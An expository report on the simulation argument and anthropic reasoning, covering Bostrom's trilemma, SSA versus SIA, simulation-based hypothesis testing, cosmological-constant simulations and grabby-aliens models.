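# Simulation arguments and anthropic inference: what simulated worlds can reveal about the world that runs them

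## The simulation argument and the rules for reasoning about one's own place

Simulation arguments draw conclusions about the real world from the possibility that computers could run whole worlds with conscious people in them. They rely on anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that evidence always comes to an observer who exists in some particular place. In this report, "simulators" are whoever or whatever runs such worlds, and "simulated people" are the conscious inhabitants. If such worlds exist, we can ask what the simulators can learn from them, including about their own world, and what simulated people can learn about the simulators, given that everything they observe comes out of the computation.

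We cannot simply assume that we are not simulated ourselves. From the inside, a good simulation could look just like the base world, the world that no other world simulates. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) asked what we should believe about our own case, and most of the later literature starts from his answer.

### Bostrom's three propositions

Bostrom's argument concerns ancestor simulations, which replay the entire mental history of a civilisation up to the stage he calls "posthuman". A civilisation reaches that stage, or matures, when it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and limits on material and energy allow. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

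1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development survives to maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument does not settle which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide credence (degree of belief) roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to the hypothesis that we live in a simulation but declines to give a figure. He adds that people who hear the argument often find one of the propositions obvious but differ on which.

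Popular accounts tend to turn this into an argument that we probably live in a simulation. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, calls that version "the classic argument" and points out that it needs the extra premise that simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people. Bostrom does not assert this premise, and someone who gives it a credence of one third can consistently give the same credence to being simulated.

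The reasoning behind the disjunction is a count. Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that mature, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. For every civilisation there are then H unsimulated people and, on average, pNH simulated ones. The share of all these people who live in simulations is

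f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

If p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, then pN = 10 and f = 10/11, so about 91% of people live in simulations even though 99% of civilisations die out early.

Bostrom gets from the formula to the three propositions by writing N as qM, where q is the share of mature civilisations interested in ancestor simulations and M is the number that each interested civilisation runs. He argues from estimates of the computing power required that M would be enormous. For f to stay well below one, pq must then be about 1/M or smaller, so p or q must be tiny. If M is a million, for example, f stays below one half only if pq is less than one in a million, which requires p or q to be less than one in a thousand.

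"Almost no" is vague here. The value N = 1,000 in the worked example could arise because one mature civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations. Most people would call both p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 "almost none", yet f is still 0.91, so the propositions can all be true together. Small values of p and q avoid the third proposition only if their product is about 1/M or smaller. Here pq is one in 100,000, which is ten times 1/M.

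This makes the second proposition demanding, because it requires that virtually no mature civilisation contains anyone with the wish, the means and the freedom to run ancestor simulations. Harris still defends it in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, arguing that a civilisation that runs simulations risks having its own world switched off by anyone simulating it. On *The Simulation Argument*, a web page with comments on replies to his paper, Bostrom answers that a tiny fraction of civilisations, or a few individuals acting against the interests of the rest, could still produce most people like us. This seems right, given the size of M. A general reason for caution lowers q, but unless p is also tiny, it would have to lower q by a factor comparable with M.

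### An averaging error and two repairs

H cancels in the formula but should not, because it stands for two different averages, as Bostrom and Kulczycki pointed out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). For unsimulated people it is the average population over all civilisations, but for simulated people it should be the average over those that mature and run simulations, because an ancestor simulation replays only the history of a civilisation that got that far. If such civilisations have unusually small populations before they mature, the formula overstates f.

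They built a case in which this makes the argument fail. A similar case with simpler numbers is a universe that contains a hundred civilisations. Ninety-nine of them mature after only 1,000 people have lived in each, and each then runs 100 ancestor simulations. The hundredth dies out after a billion people have lived in it. Here p = 0.99 and N = 100, so the formula gives f = 0.99. But there are 9.9 million simulated people and about a billion unsimulated ones, so the true share is about 1 per cent. All three propositions are therefore false, because nearly every civilisation matures, every mature civilisation runs simulations, and nearly everyone lives outside a simulation.

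One repair adds the assumption that average populations before maturity do not differ by an astronomically large factor between civilisations that run many simulations and those that do not. Bostrom and Kulczycki illustrate how large a difference this allows. Suppose that simulating civilisations rarely have far fewer than 100 billion people, about the number of humans born so far, before they mature. For the populations to differ by a factor of more than a million, the other civilisations would need to average over 100 million billion people each. With 20 billion people alive at any time, they would have to last five million generations, or about 100 million years, without going extinct or maturing.

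The other repair removes total population from the comparison by counting only people who share some fact about their place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki take the first processor to run at 1 MHz and rank everyone by how close their birth was to its creation. Suppose your rank is one billion. Any history that contains a person of that rank contains exactly one, however many people live in it. So if simulated histories outnumber unsimulated ones, and a substantial share of the histories that simulators replay include such a person, most people of your rank live in simulations. The repair also requires that you have no other evidence that you are outside a simulation. If we had reason to believe that every simulating civilisation starts running simulations within a year of its first 1 MHz processor, and shuts down any simulation that falls behind this schedule, the decades that have already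 passed would count against our being simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no such evidence.

*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, an unpublished draft (Wehr, 2017), put the repairs into formal logic and found a mismatch in the first one. Let T be the number of simulations a civilisation must run to count as running a "significant number". According to the 2011 text, the argument holds if populations differ by no more than a factor of one million, but the proof in its appendix assumes that they differ by no more than T divided by one million. Wehr shows that T must be about a trillion if the factor is one million, as the text states, and if "almost no" means 1 per cent and "almost all" means 99 per cent.

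The disjunction still holds after this correction, and on Bostrom's estimates of the computation required, a single planet-sized computer could complete a trillion ancestor simulations in under a fortnight. But the second proposition is now that almost no civilisation runs that many, which is much easier to believe than that almost none runs any.

### The assumption that a computation can be conscious

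All these counts treat simulated people as people. Bostrom assumes substrate independence, the view that minds can arise in many kinds of physical system, including silicon, if the system carries out the right computations. He concedes that this view is somewhat controversial, but he needs only a fairly modest version of it, in which a computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, say down to individual synapses, would in fact have experiences. The view need not be a necessary truth, and he does not claim that every program that behaves like a human would be conscious.

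If the assumption is false, ancestor simulations contain no observers, and f is zero whatever the values of p and N. The third proposition is then false, but neither of the others has to be true, because civilisations could mature and run trillions of simulations without observers. Any conscious being could also infer that its experience does not come from a computation, so no simulated people would exist to wonder about their simulators. The simulators could still run worlds and read off events, counts or texts, and would lose only the inferences that depend on the number of conscious observers.

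Dainton's paper *Innocence Lost*, listed in *The Simulation Argument*, argues that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness. A living brain fed computed sensations would be an obvious candidate for such a life. But Bostrom's figures do not apply to such cases, because they are estimates for brains that run as software.

One can reason about whether one is simulated without first settling whether conscious simulations are possible. Thomas notes that "likely" in this debate means likely on one's evidence, so a person could be right to think that they are probably simulated even if, unknown to them, conscious simulations are impossible.

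### From a population to oneself

The share f describes a population, so working out what any one person should believe about their own position requires a further rule. One example can illustrate all the rules in use. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, she creates a hundred people, one in each of rooms 1 to 100. The rooms look identical from inside, and every occupant knows the set-up.

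The indifference principle is the rule that you should divide your credence equally among the observers you cannot tell apart from yourself. If the experimenter announces that the coin landed tails, each occupant should have a credence of 1/100 that they are in room 1. Similarly, if you know that a share x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x.

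Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If x per cent of the population carry it and you have never had your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be x per cent, even though carriers and non-carriers have quite different lives and thoughts. He also appeals to betting. When nearly everyone is simulated, nearly everyone who follows the principle and bets that they are simulated wins. He replies in much the same way to the suggestion that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come, arguing that if everybody guessed that they were early, almost everybody would be wrong.

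Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, was willing to accept the argument only up to this step. He argued that when a person has specific information about whether they have some property, they should rely on that information rather than on general facts about how common the property is. Bostrom's principle applies only where such information is missing. Weatherson considered that restricted reading, along with others, and held that none of them is enough to support the argument. Thomas nonetheless describes principles of this type as relatively uncontroversial among philosophers who work on the subject.

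The principle covers only the question of which observer one is. To reason about whether the coin landed heads or tails, the occupants need a rule for comparing worlds with different numbers of people, and there are two competing rules of this kind.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from the actual observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the group of observers you count yourself among for this purpose, such as the occupants of the rooms. Whichever way the coin lands, every occupant wakes in a room that looks like yours, so waking there gives you no evidence about the toss, and your credence in tails stays at 1/2.

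Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should weight each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation that it implies. Tails implies a hundred such observers and heads implies one, so your credence in tails on waking should be 100/101. The rules still give different answers if you then learn your room number.

| What you know | Credence in tails under SSA | Credence in tails under SIA |
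|---|---|---|
| You are in one of the rooms | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| You are in room 1 | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Each rule has a result that many people find hard to accept. Under SSA, an occupant of room 1 becomes about 99 per cent sure that a fair coin landed heads. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with our early position in human history as evidence that few people will come after us. Bostrom insists that his own argument needs a weaker assumption, since the doomsday argument requires us to reason as random members of all humanity even though we know which century we live in. SIA has the opposite problem of favouring theories with more observers. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a blog essay, describes two theories, the first of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the second. SIA favours the first by a factor of a trillion.

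SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose the class includes the experimenter as well as the occupants. On heads it has two members, one of whom is in a room; on tails it has 101, of whom 100 are in rooms. Finding yourself in a room is now mild evidence for tails, and your credence in tails rises from 1/2 to about 0.66, even though the coin and the rooms are the same as before. The indifference principle is less vulnerable to this problem. Thomas lets the class be stipulated, and any class will do if one knows the relevant proportion within it and has little further evidence that bears on the question.

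SSA and SIA give the same result for the step from f to one's own credence, because that step takes place within a single world. They can give different credences for Bostrom's three propositions. If both start with the same number of civilisations, a universe full of ancestor simulations contains far more people in our situation than one in which civilisations die out early, so SIA raises credence in the third proposition. SSA does not raise it for this reason, as long as the reference class contains only people whose evidence is like ours.

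## How a set of simulated worlds tests a hypothesis

Simulators can use the worlds they run to test hypotheses, including hypotheses about their own world. They run worlds in which a hypothesis is true, measure how often those worlds resemble what they have observed, and do the same for rival hypotheses. An ensemble is the whole set of these worlds, which may differ in their laws, settings or random seeds. An output is anything the simulators read from a world, such as a count, an event or a text that its inhabitants wrote.

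Statisticians already work this way with simulated worlds far too simple to contain anyone. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) distinguishes forward problems, which go from causes to observations, from inverse problems, which go from observations back to causes. A single simulation solves only the forward problem, but statisticians can approximately solve the inverse problem by running many simulations with different causes and seeing which results match the actual observations. This works even when nobody can write down a formula for the probability of the observations. The technique is called approximate Bayesian computation, and the paper traces it to work published in 1984 and 1997.

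### The procedure

Suppose that astronomers want to know how their planet got its large moon. Either the planet's gravity captured a passing body, or a collision threw up debris that gathered into a moon. They could proceed as follows:

1. Give each hypothesis a prior, which is its probability before the test. Here each gets 1/2.
2. For each world, draw at random the settings that the hypothesis leaves open, such as the mass, speed and angle of the incoming body. More plausible values should come up more often.
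3. Run 10,000 worlds under each hypothesis.
4. Keep the worlds that end up with a moon like the real one and discard the rest.
5. Compare the shares that survive.

Suppose that 50 capture worlds and 200 collision worlds survive. The estimated probability of the evidence is then 0.005 if capture is true and 0.02 if collision is true. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, is 4 in favour of collision. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability after the test:

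P(collision | moon) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.8.

The posterior probability of capture is the remaining 0.2. Counting the survivors gives the same result, since 200 of the 250 are collision worlds, but only because the priors and the numbers of runs are equal. If earlier evidence had made capture ten times as probable as collision, the likelihood ratio would still be 4, but the posterior for collision would be 4/14, or about 0.29. If the astronomers ran more worlds of one kind because those worlds took less computation, they would have to compare survival rates instead of raw counts.

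This method is called rejection sampling. Besides comparing the hypotheses, we can use the settings of the 200 surviving collision worlds to see which collisions could have produced the moon. The method also penalises hypotheses that need luck. If collisions give the right moon only within a narrow range of speeds, few collision worlds survive, even if nearly every collision at the ideal speed would succeed.

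Each surviving world counts once here. Weighting worlds by their number of observers instead can reverse the answer, as illustrated by a toy ensemble in *Are There Many Worlds?* (Gerig, 2014).

No simulated moon will match the real one exactly, so the astronomers must decide how close a match to accept. A wider tolerance keeps more worlds but discards evidence. Suppose they compare a single quantity whose real value is 2. Its simulated values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 under the first hypothesis and on 2 under the second. They simulate 10,000 worlds under each hypothesis. If they keep worlds within 0.1 of the real value, they keep about 109 from the first hypothesis and 797 from the second, which gives the second a posterior of 0.88. If they keep worlds within 2, they keep about 5,000 and 9,545, and the posterior falls to 0.66. If the tolerance is wide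 enough to keep every world, the posterior equals the prior.

### Sampling error and rare evidence

The counts of 50 and 200 depend partly on luck, and another 20,000 worlds with new seeds would give slightly different ones. If each of n independent runs has probability p of matching, the number of matches has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). When matches are rare this is close to the square root of the expected count, so it is about 7 for the capture worlds and 14 for the collision worlds. The relative error of the likelihood ratio combines the two:

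√(1/50 + 1/200) ≈ 0.16.

A 95 per cent interval for the ratio is roughly 2.9 to 5.5, so the posterior probability of collision is between about 0.75 and 0.85.

If the astronomers also require the moon's orbit to have the right tilt, and only one in fifty of the earlier survivors passes, the expected counts fall to 1 capture world and 4 collision worlds. The relative error in their ratio rises to √(1 + 1/4), or about 112 per cent. In about 37 per cent of these experiments, no capture world would survive. Finding no matches in 10,000 runs only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a match is below about 3 in 10,000. A naive calculation would treat that probability as zero and give collision a posterior of 1 if any collision world survived.

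Estimating a probability p with relative error r takes about 1/(pr²) simulated worlds. An error of 10 per cent requires 20,000 worlds if p is 0.005, and 100 million if p is one in a million. Evidence soon becomes this rare as details are added, since only about one world in a million matches twenty independent yes-or-no details that each have even odds.

Simulators can check the procedure on cases where they know the answer. They treat one simulated world as if it were the real one, run the test, and see what posterior it gives the hypothesis that produced that world. Over many trials, hypotheses that receive a posterior of 0.8 should be true about 80 per cent of the time. Bürkner and colleagues describe simulation-based calibration, a version of this check for settings. They warn that passing it is not sufficient, since a method that ignores the evidence and always returns the prior can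 also pass.

### What an output can contain

The astronomers end up with a probability for a real event that no computer observed. They supplied all the information about the real moon through the laws of motion, the priors and the measurements used to filter the runs, and the runs only computed what those inputs imply.

The same limit applies to any output. If a computer works correctly, its output depends only on the program, the inputs and the random seed. Let W stand for the facts about the simulators' world, X for the program, inputs and seed together, and Y for the output. Once X is fixed, Y does not depend any further on W. In that situation, the data-processing inequality of information theory states that

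I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

Here I(W; Y) is the mutual information between W and Y, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about W. No output, however long or surprising, can contain more information about the simulators' world than the simulators put in. If the seed is unrelated to W and to the rest of X, the output can contain no more information about W than the program and inputs do. Suppose nobody knows how many planets orbit a certain star, and nothing in the program or inputs depends on the number. Then a simulated astronomer's report on a star of the same name, however careful, is no evidence of how many planets orbit the real one.

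Simulators nonetheless learn from their worlds, because they do not know all the consequences of what they put in. An ideal reasoner who knew the program, inputs and seed, and immediately saw everything that followed from them, would learn nothing from the output, but anyone else could learn something. For example, a person can write a few lines of code that print the digits of pi and not know the billionth digit until the program runs.

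In a statistical example, Bürkner and colleagues drew two groups of 40 numbers from the same highly skewed distribution and compared the averages with a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two groups. The textbook approximation misjudged how often differences of a given size arise by chance, whereas 10,000 simulated data sets gave almost exactly the right frequencies. The definition of the distribution already determined those frequencies, but it took simulation to find them.

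Texts by simulated people can be useful for the same reason. A simulated historian's chronicle is evidence about the simulators' past only to the extent that the program and the filter make the two histories similar. A simulated mathematician's proof can be useful without that similarity, because a valid proof is valid in every world and the simulators can check it themselves.

### Apparent exceptions

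Some computers take their random seeds from physical noise, such as tiny voltage fluctuations in a circuit. The seed then contains information about the simulators' world, some of which may be recoverable from the output. The inequality still holds because the seed is part of X, but each bit of seed can raise the limit by up to one bit. Most of this information is about the state of a circuit at one moment, which the simulators could have measured directly.

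Hardware faults break the assumption behind the inequality. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory during a run, the output depends on something that was not in the program, the inputs or the seed. Simulators could detect this by running the same world twice on a machine that normally gives identical results, and they could learn something about the radiation around the computer from how often the results differ. In a world with chaotic weather, one flipped bit might alter every later storm, but it would still add little information. With a trillion bits of memory and a trillion steps, specifying which bit flipped and when takes only about 80 bits.

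In a third case, the simulated people are so similar to the simulators that their behaviour is evidence about the simulators. Suppose the simulators scan their own brains, run the copies, and give them an opportunity to break a treaty. If nine in ten copies break it, the simulators have learned something about what they themselves would do. The inequality still holds, because the scans already contained this information. But the simulators did not know what the scans implied, so they learn something new about their own world by running the copies.

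A weaker form of this inference does not require copying. Suppose 100 simulated civilisations match the simulators' history up to the present, and 70 of them go to war within the next century. If the model represents people's motives accurately, the simulators have reason to put the probability of war in their own world near 0.7. But the forecast may stop applying once they read it, because they can react to it and the simulated civilisations may have had no such forecast.

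### Wrong models

More runs reduce sampling error but do not correct mistakes in the program. Suppose the astronomers' programs leave out the drag of gas around the young planet. With drag included, 800 capture worlds in 10,000 would end up with the right moon instead of 50, while the collision figure would stay at 200. The correct posterior for collision is then 0.2. If the astronomers run a million worlds of each kind without drag, about 5,000 capture worlds and 20,000 collision worlds end up with the right moon, and the 95 per cent interval for the posterior narrows to between 0.795 and 0.805, far from the correct value.

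More evidence can make the error worse. Suppose there are five independent pieces of evidence, and for each one the faulty programs give a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of collision when the correct ratio is 4 against. The ratios multiply to 1,024, so with even prior odds the faulty programs give collision a posterior probability of 0.999 when the correct value is 0.001.

The answer can also be wrong because the true hypothesis is not on the list. If the moon formed in some third way, and the match rates for capture and collision are 1 and 4 in a million, the posteriors are still 0.2 and 0.8, because they must add up to one. A very low match rate is a warning sign that the true hypothesis is missing, but it doesn't prove it, because detailed evidence makes matches rare even under a true hypothesis.

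A calibration check will not reveal any of these faults, because the simulators generate the test cases with the same programs. A more useful check is to compare the simulated worlds with the real one on features that the filter did not use. Bürkner and colleagues also describe a check to make before the test, in which the simulators choose a simple summary of the output, decide which values would be plausible, and see whether the simulated values fall in that range. Independent programs by different teams provide another check.

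### Simulated universes and the cosmological constant

Cosmologists have used simulated universes to test an explanation of the cosmological constant, written Λ, the term in Einstein's equations that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its observed value is at least 60 powers of ten smaller than simple estimates from particle physics. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed an anthropic explanation. If Λ varies across many universes, matter in most of them flies apart before galaxies can form, so those universes have no observers. Observers should therefore find a small value. Weinberg argued that known physics does not single out zero, so all values within the narrow range that allows galaxies to form should be equally probable before accounting for observers, an assumption called a flat prior.

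Testing the explanation requires knowing how quickly star formation declines as Λ increases. In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018) simulated seven universes using EAGLE, a code that follows dark matter, gas, stars and black holes. They set Λ to 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 times the observed value. Each universe started from the same arrangement of about 106 million particles, in a box that would now be about 80 million light years across in our universe.

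These universes contain no simulated people, so stars serve as a proxy for observers. Each run also takes too much computing time for cosmologists to draw thousands of values of Λ at random and discard those that produce no observers. They run a few values instead and weight each by the number of observers they expect it to produce. A universe without stars gets a weight of zero, which has the same effect as discarding it.

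In the EAGLE runs, even a tenfold increase in Λ had only a small effect on the number of stars. Star formation in our universe peaks about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the expansion starts to accelerate only at 7.6 billion years, when most of the matter that will ever fall into galaxies has already done so. At 100 times the observed value, about 0.5 per cent of ordinary matter turned into stars, compared with 4 per cent after 20 billion years when Λ was zero. One reason is that when Λ is large, the expansion carries away the gas that exploding stars and black holes blow out of galaxies. In our universe, much of this gas falls back within about a billion years and forms new stars.

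*The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* (Oh, Peacock and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a different code, Enzo, and followed some universes for about 100 billion years. Five of its nine runs had different values of Λ, and the other four changed how unevenly matter was spread at the start. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) used equations for the growth of galaxies instead of a simulation, which made it possible to consider values of Λ up to 100,000 times the observed one and add up star formation over an unlimited future.

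With a flat prior, and with observers in proportion to the stars that a given amount of matter forms, the results were as follows.

| Work | Method | Λ that the median observer finds (observed value = 1) | Chance of a value no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | EAGLE simulations | 59 | 1.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | Enzo simulations | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Equations | 539 | 0.5% |

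All three place our universe at the low end of the range, but the highest chance is about 25 times the lowest. They differ mainly in how steeply star formation declines as Λ increases. Between the observed Λ and 100 times that value, the share of matter that becomes stars falls by a factor of about 160 in the Enzo runs, about 6 on the curve that Oh and colleagues fitted to the EAGLE results, and about 5 in the equations. When the decline is shallow, most observers live at large values of Λ because the flat prior assigns much more probability there. The EAGLE median also depends on where the range stops, and rises to about 200 times the observed value if one extrapolates beyond 300 times that value.

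The disagreement probably comes from the models. Sampling error does not explain it, since Barnes and colleagues changed the random seeds in test runs and got broadly the same history of star formation. Individual stars are too small for these codes to resolve, so programmers use simplified recipes for star formation and adjust them to match galaxies in our universe. Barnes and colleagues argue that the recipes should also work in universes with a different Λ, because star formation depends on conditions inside gas clouds far smaller than the scales on which Λ acts. Nobody can check this by observing another universe. Sorini and colleagues use equations that do not explicitly include the energy that black holes release into galaxies, and they acknowledge that adding it might raise their figure.

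Oh and colleagues conclude that the disagreement should count as extra uncertainty in the prediction. A simple average of the three figures is about 5 per cent, too high to rule out the explanation but too low to give it much support.

The assumptions made before any simulation matter even more. Sorini and colleagues found that the chance of a value of Λ as small as ours rises from 0.5 to 39 per cent if the prior is flat in the energy scale of the vacuum (the fourth root of its density) instead of in Λ. They know of no compelling argument for that prior. Barnes and colleagues tried two rules that count only observers within a limited region, defined by which events could affect one another. The chance then rose to between 73 and 93 per cent.

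Those high figures come almost entirely from the counting rules, because the region shrinks as Λ grows. When Barnes and colleagues gave every universe the same star formation as the universe with no cosmological constant, the predicted values barely changed. They insist that a theory of many universes must justify its own counting rule, since a suitable rule could make any value of Λ practically certain.

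The 1.9 per cent from the EAGLE runs needs a comparison with a rival theory, just as the 0.005 for capture in the moon example meant little without the 0.02 for collision. A theory that made so small a value certain would have a likelihood ratio of about 50 in its favour. None of the percentages above is the probability that other universes exist. Oh and colleagues add that the calculation is the same whether those universes exist or are merely possible. The runs therefore test the combination of a flat prior, a model of star formation and a rule for counting observers.

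All three studies also leave out negative values of Λ, which eventually make a universe collapse, although Weinberg's flat prior covers them. Oh and colleagues point out that if most observers turned out to live in collapsing universes, this approach could not explain the positive value we observe.

Huang (2026) considers a negative Λ in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, where a field of extremely light particles, called axions, temporarily outweighs Λ and makes the expansion accelerate. Huang solves equations for the expansion of each universe, rather than simulating its galaxies, and estimates how long that universe could contain observers. The sampling method moves step by step through the possible settings and samples more often from those that allow observers for longer, which avoids many of the wasted runs of rejection sampling.

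Depending on the prior for the axion's mass, 39 or 43 per cent of the sampled observation times fall when matter makes up between 10 and 90 per cent of the universe's energy. Today it makes up about 30 per cent of our universe's energy. The model therefore makes it unsurprising that matter and dark energy, which causes the acceleration, now have similar densities. Huang does not claim that weighting universes by observation time is better than the alternatives, and notes that different schemes can give drastically different predictions.

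Sorini and colleagues suggest their low figure may mean other constants vary as well as Λ. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) uses a framework in which other constants do vary, and calculates the number of observers in a universe by multiplying the number of protons, the number of stars per proton and the number of observers per star. The last factor is highly sensitive to assumptions about what makes a place habitable.

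## How the observers in simulated worlds are counted

The astronomers who simulated moons counted each surviving world once. But a surviving world may contain one civilisation with evidence like the astronomers', or thousands, and such civilisations may be most of those in that world or a tiny share. Simulators who use an ensemble to learn about their own world must also account for being observers in that world, and the rule they choose for this can reverse the result.

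### One ensemble, three results

Suppose the simulators compare two hypotheses with equal priors. Under the crowded hypothesis a world contains a million civilisations, and under the sparse hypothesis it contains ten. The simulators run 10,000 worlds of each kind and look for civilisations with the same evidence as their own. They find such civilisations in 50 of the crowded worlds, with 1,000 in each, and in 200 of the sparse worlds, with one in each.

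The match rates are 0.005 and 0.02, as in the moon example, so counting worlds favours the sparse hypothesis by 4 to 1.

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation, and here we can count civilisations instead of observers. The crowded worlds contain 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 civilisations and the sparse worlds contain 200, so SIA favours the crowded hypothesis by 250 to 1.

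Under SSA, we judge each hypothesis by the probability that a random member of the reference class would be in our situation. Here the class contains all civilisations. If we pick a random crowded world and then a random civilisation within it, the probability that the civilisation is in our situation is 0.005 × 0.001, or 5 in a million. For a sparse world, it is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in a thousand. Under SSA, our situation therefore favours the sparse hypothesis by 400 to 1.

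Each rule corresponds to a different way of reading data out of the same runs.

| Rule | What the simulators read from each world | Expected matches, crowded | Expected matches, sparse | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting worlds | Whether it contains any match | 50 | 200 | 4 to 1 for sparse |
| SIA | Every civilisation that matches | 50,000 | 200 | 250 to 1 for crowded |
| SSA | One civilisation drawn at random | 0.05 | 20 | 400 to 1 for sparse |

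In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) use the random draw to explain their own method. They imagine a simulation that returns either the details of one inhabitant or a message that there are none.

The SSA figure depends on the choice of reference class, even when the worlds themselves stay the same. Suppose all ten civilisations in a sparse world have reached the simulators' level of technology, but only 2,000 of the million in a crowded world have. If the class contains only civilisations at that level, the matching share of a crowded world rises from 1/1,000 to 1/2, while the share of a sparse world stays at 1/10. The expected matches are now 25 and 20, so SSA slightly favours the crowded hypothesis.

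If we narrow the class to civilisations in exactly our situation, the share is 1 in every matching world, but the other worlds contain no members. If we count those empty worlds against a hypothesis, the odds are 4 to 1 for the sparse hypothesis, the same as when we count worlds. The odds become even if we instead take our own existence for granted and discard the empty worlds before comparing. The original example avoids this ambiguity because every world contains members of the class.

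SIA gives odds of 250 to 1 in all these cases. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, explains why by splitting the calculation into two steps. The first multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the number of members in the reference class, and the second multiplies the result by the share of members in our situation. For a matching crowded world, the two factors give 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 with the broad class and 2,000 × 1/2 = 1,000 with the narrower one. The size of the class cancels, provided the class includes everyone who could have had our evidence.

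### Models of expanding civilisations

The same disagreement arises when researchers estimate how common alien civilisations are. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there.

The model starts from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose evolution must complete n hard steps to produce a civilisation, and that each step would typically take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to T to the power n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

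Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should arise far in the future, and humanity is surprisingly early. Grabby civilisations would explain this. Once they have filled the universe, no empty space is left for new civilisations to arise in, so any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must be early.

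To simulate the deadline, Hanson and his co-authors scattered 100 million candidate civilisations at random through a box of space, with starting times that followed the power law. They then removed every candidate whose location an earlier civilisation would already have reached. The model needs three inputs:

- The power n comes mainly from the timing of events in the history of life on Earth. Their middle estimate is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
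- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky. Slow expansion would leave large regions visible, so they infer a speed above half that of light.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date. They assume that humanity is equally likely to have any rank in the order in which such civilisations arise.

The assumption about rank treats humanity as a random member of a class, as SSA does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published in 2022, makes this rule explicit in a larger model and compares it with other rules. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby.

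For each combination of values, the model gives the number of civilisations that arise at our date, on a planet with Earth's past and remaining habitable time, and see no grabby civilisation. SIA multiplies the prior probability of the combination by this number. SSA first divides the number by the size of the reference class. One version of the class contains civilisations that have not become grabby, and the other contains all observers, including the many that grabby civilisations create.

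| Model | Inputs | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Three quantities estimated from data | Random rank among grabby origins | Grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume; we could meet them in 0.2–2 billion years |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Eight quantities, three sets of priors | SIA | Less than 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
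| Center on Long-Term Risk | The same | SSA, civilisations that are not grabby | 64%, 85% or 92% chance that we are alone |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | The same | SSA, all observers | 68%, 89% or 95% chance that we are alone |

The three percentages in the SSA rows come from priors under which it is relatively easy, intermediate and relatively hard for life to arise. Changing the prior moves the result by less than 30 percentage points, whereas switching from SSA to SIA changes the conclusion from "we are probably alone" to "we are almost certainly not alone".

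The two models also disagree when both use SSA. Hanson and colleagues infer a high number of hard steps from Earth's history and argue that advanced life could arise on many kinds of planet, including ocean worlds around small stars. If both are true, we are early, and a deadline is needed to explain why. In the larger model, SSA can instead make us typical by favouring parameter values for which planets around long-lived stars are not habitable, so no aliens are needed.

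The Center on Long-Term Risk also traces the disagreement to a change of reference class. It argues that the estimate of three or more hard steps assumes we are typical of civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, while the claim that we are early compares us with civilisations on all planets. If we use the broader class for both and some planets stay habitable much longer than Earth, our early arrival is evidence for few hard steps, because with many hard steps nearly all civilisations would arise on the long-lived planets. The combination of many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets is then improbable from the start.

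This objection seems sound, but it does not rule out the deadline. When the Center reran the model with broad priors and assumed that the longest-lived habitable planets last at least 30 billion years, the SSA probability that we are alone fell to 59 per cent. If we were certain that planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, grabby civilisations in our future would be likely even under SSA. Someone who uses SSA therefore has good reason to find out whether these stars have habitable planets, while someone who uses SIA expects other civilisations either way.

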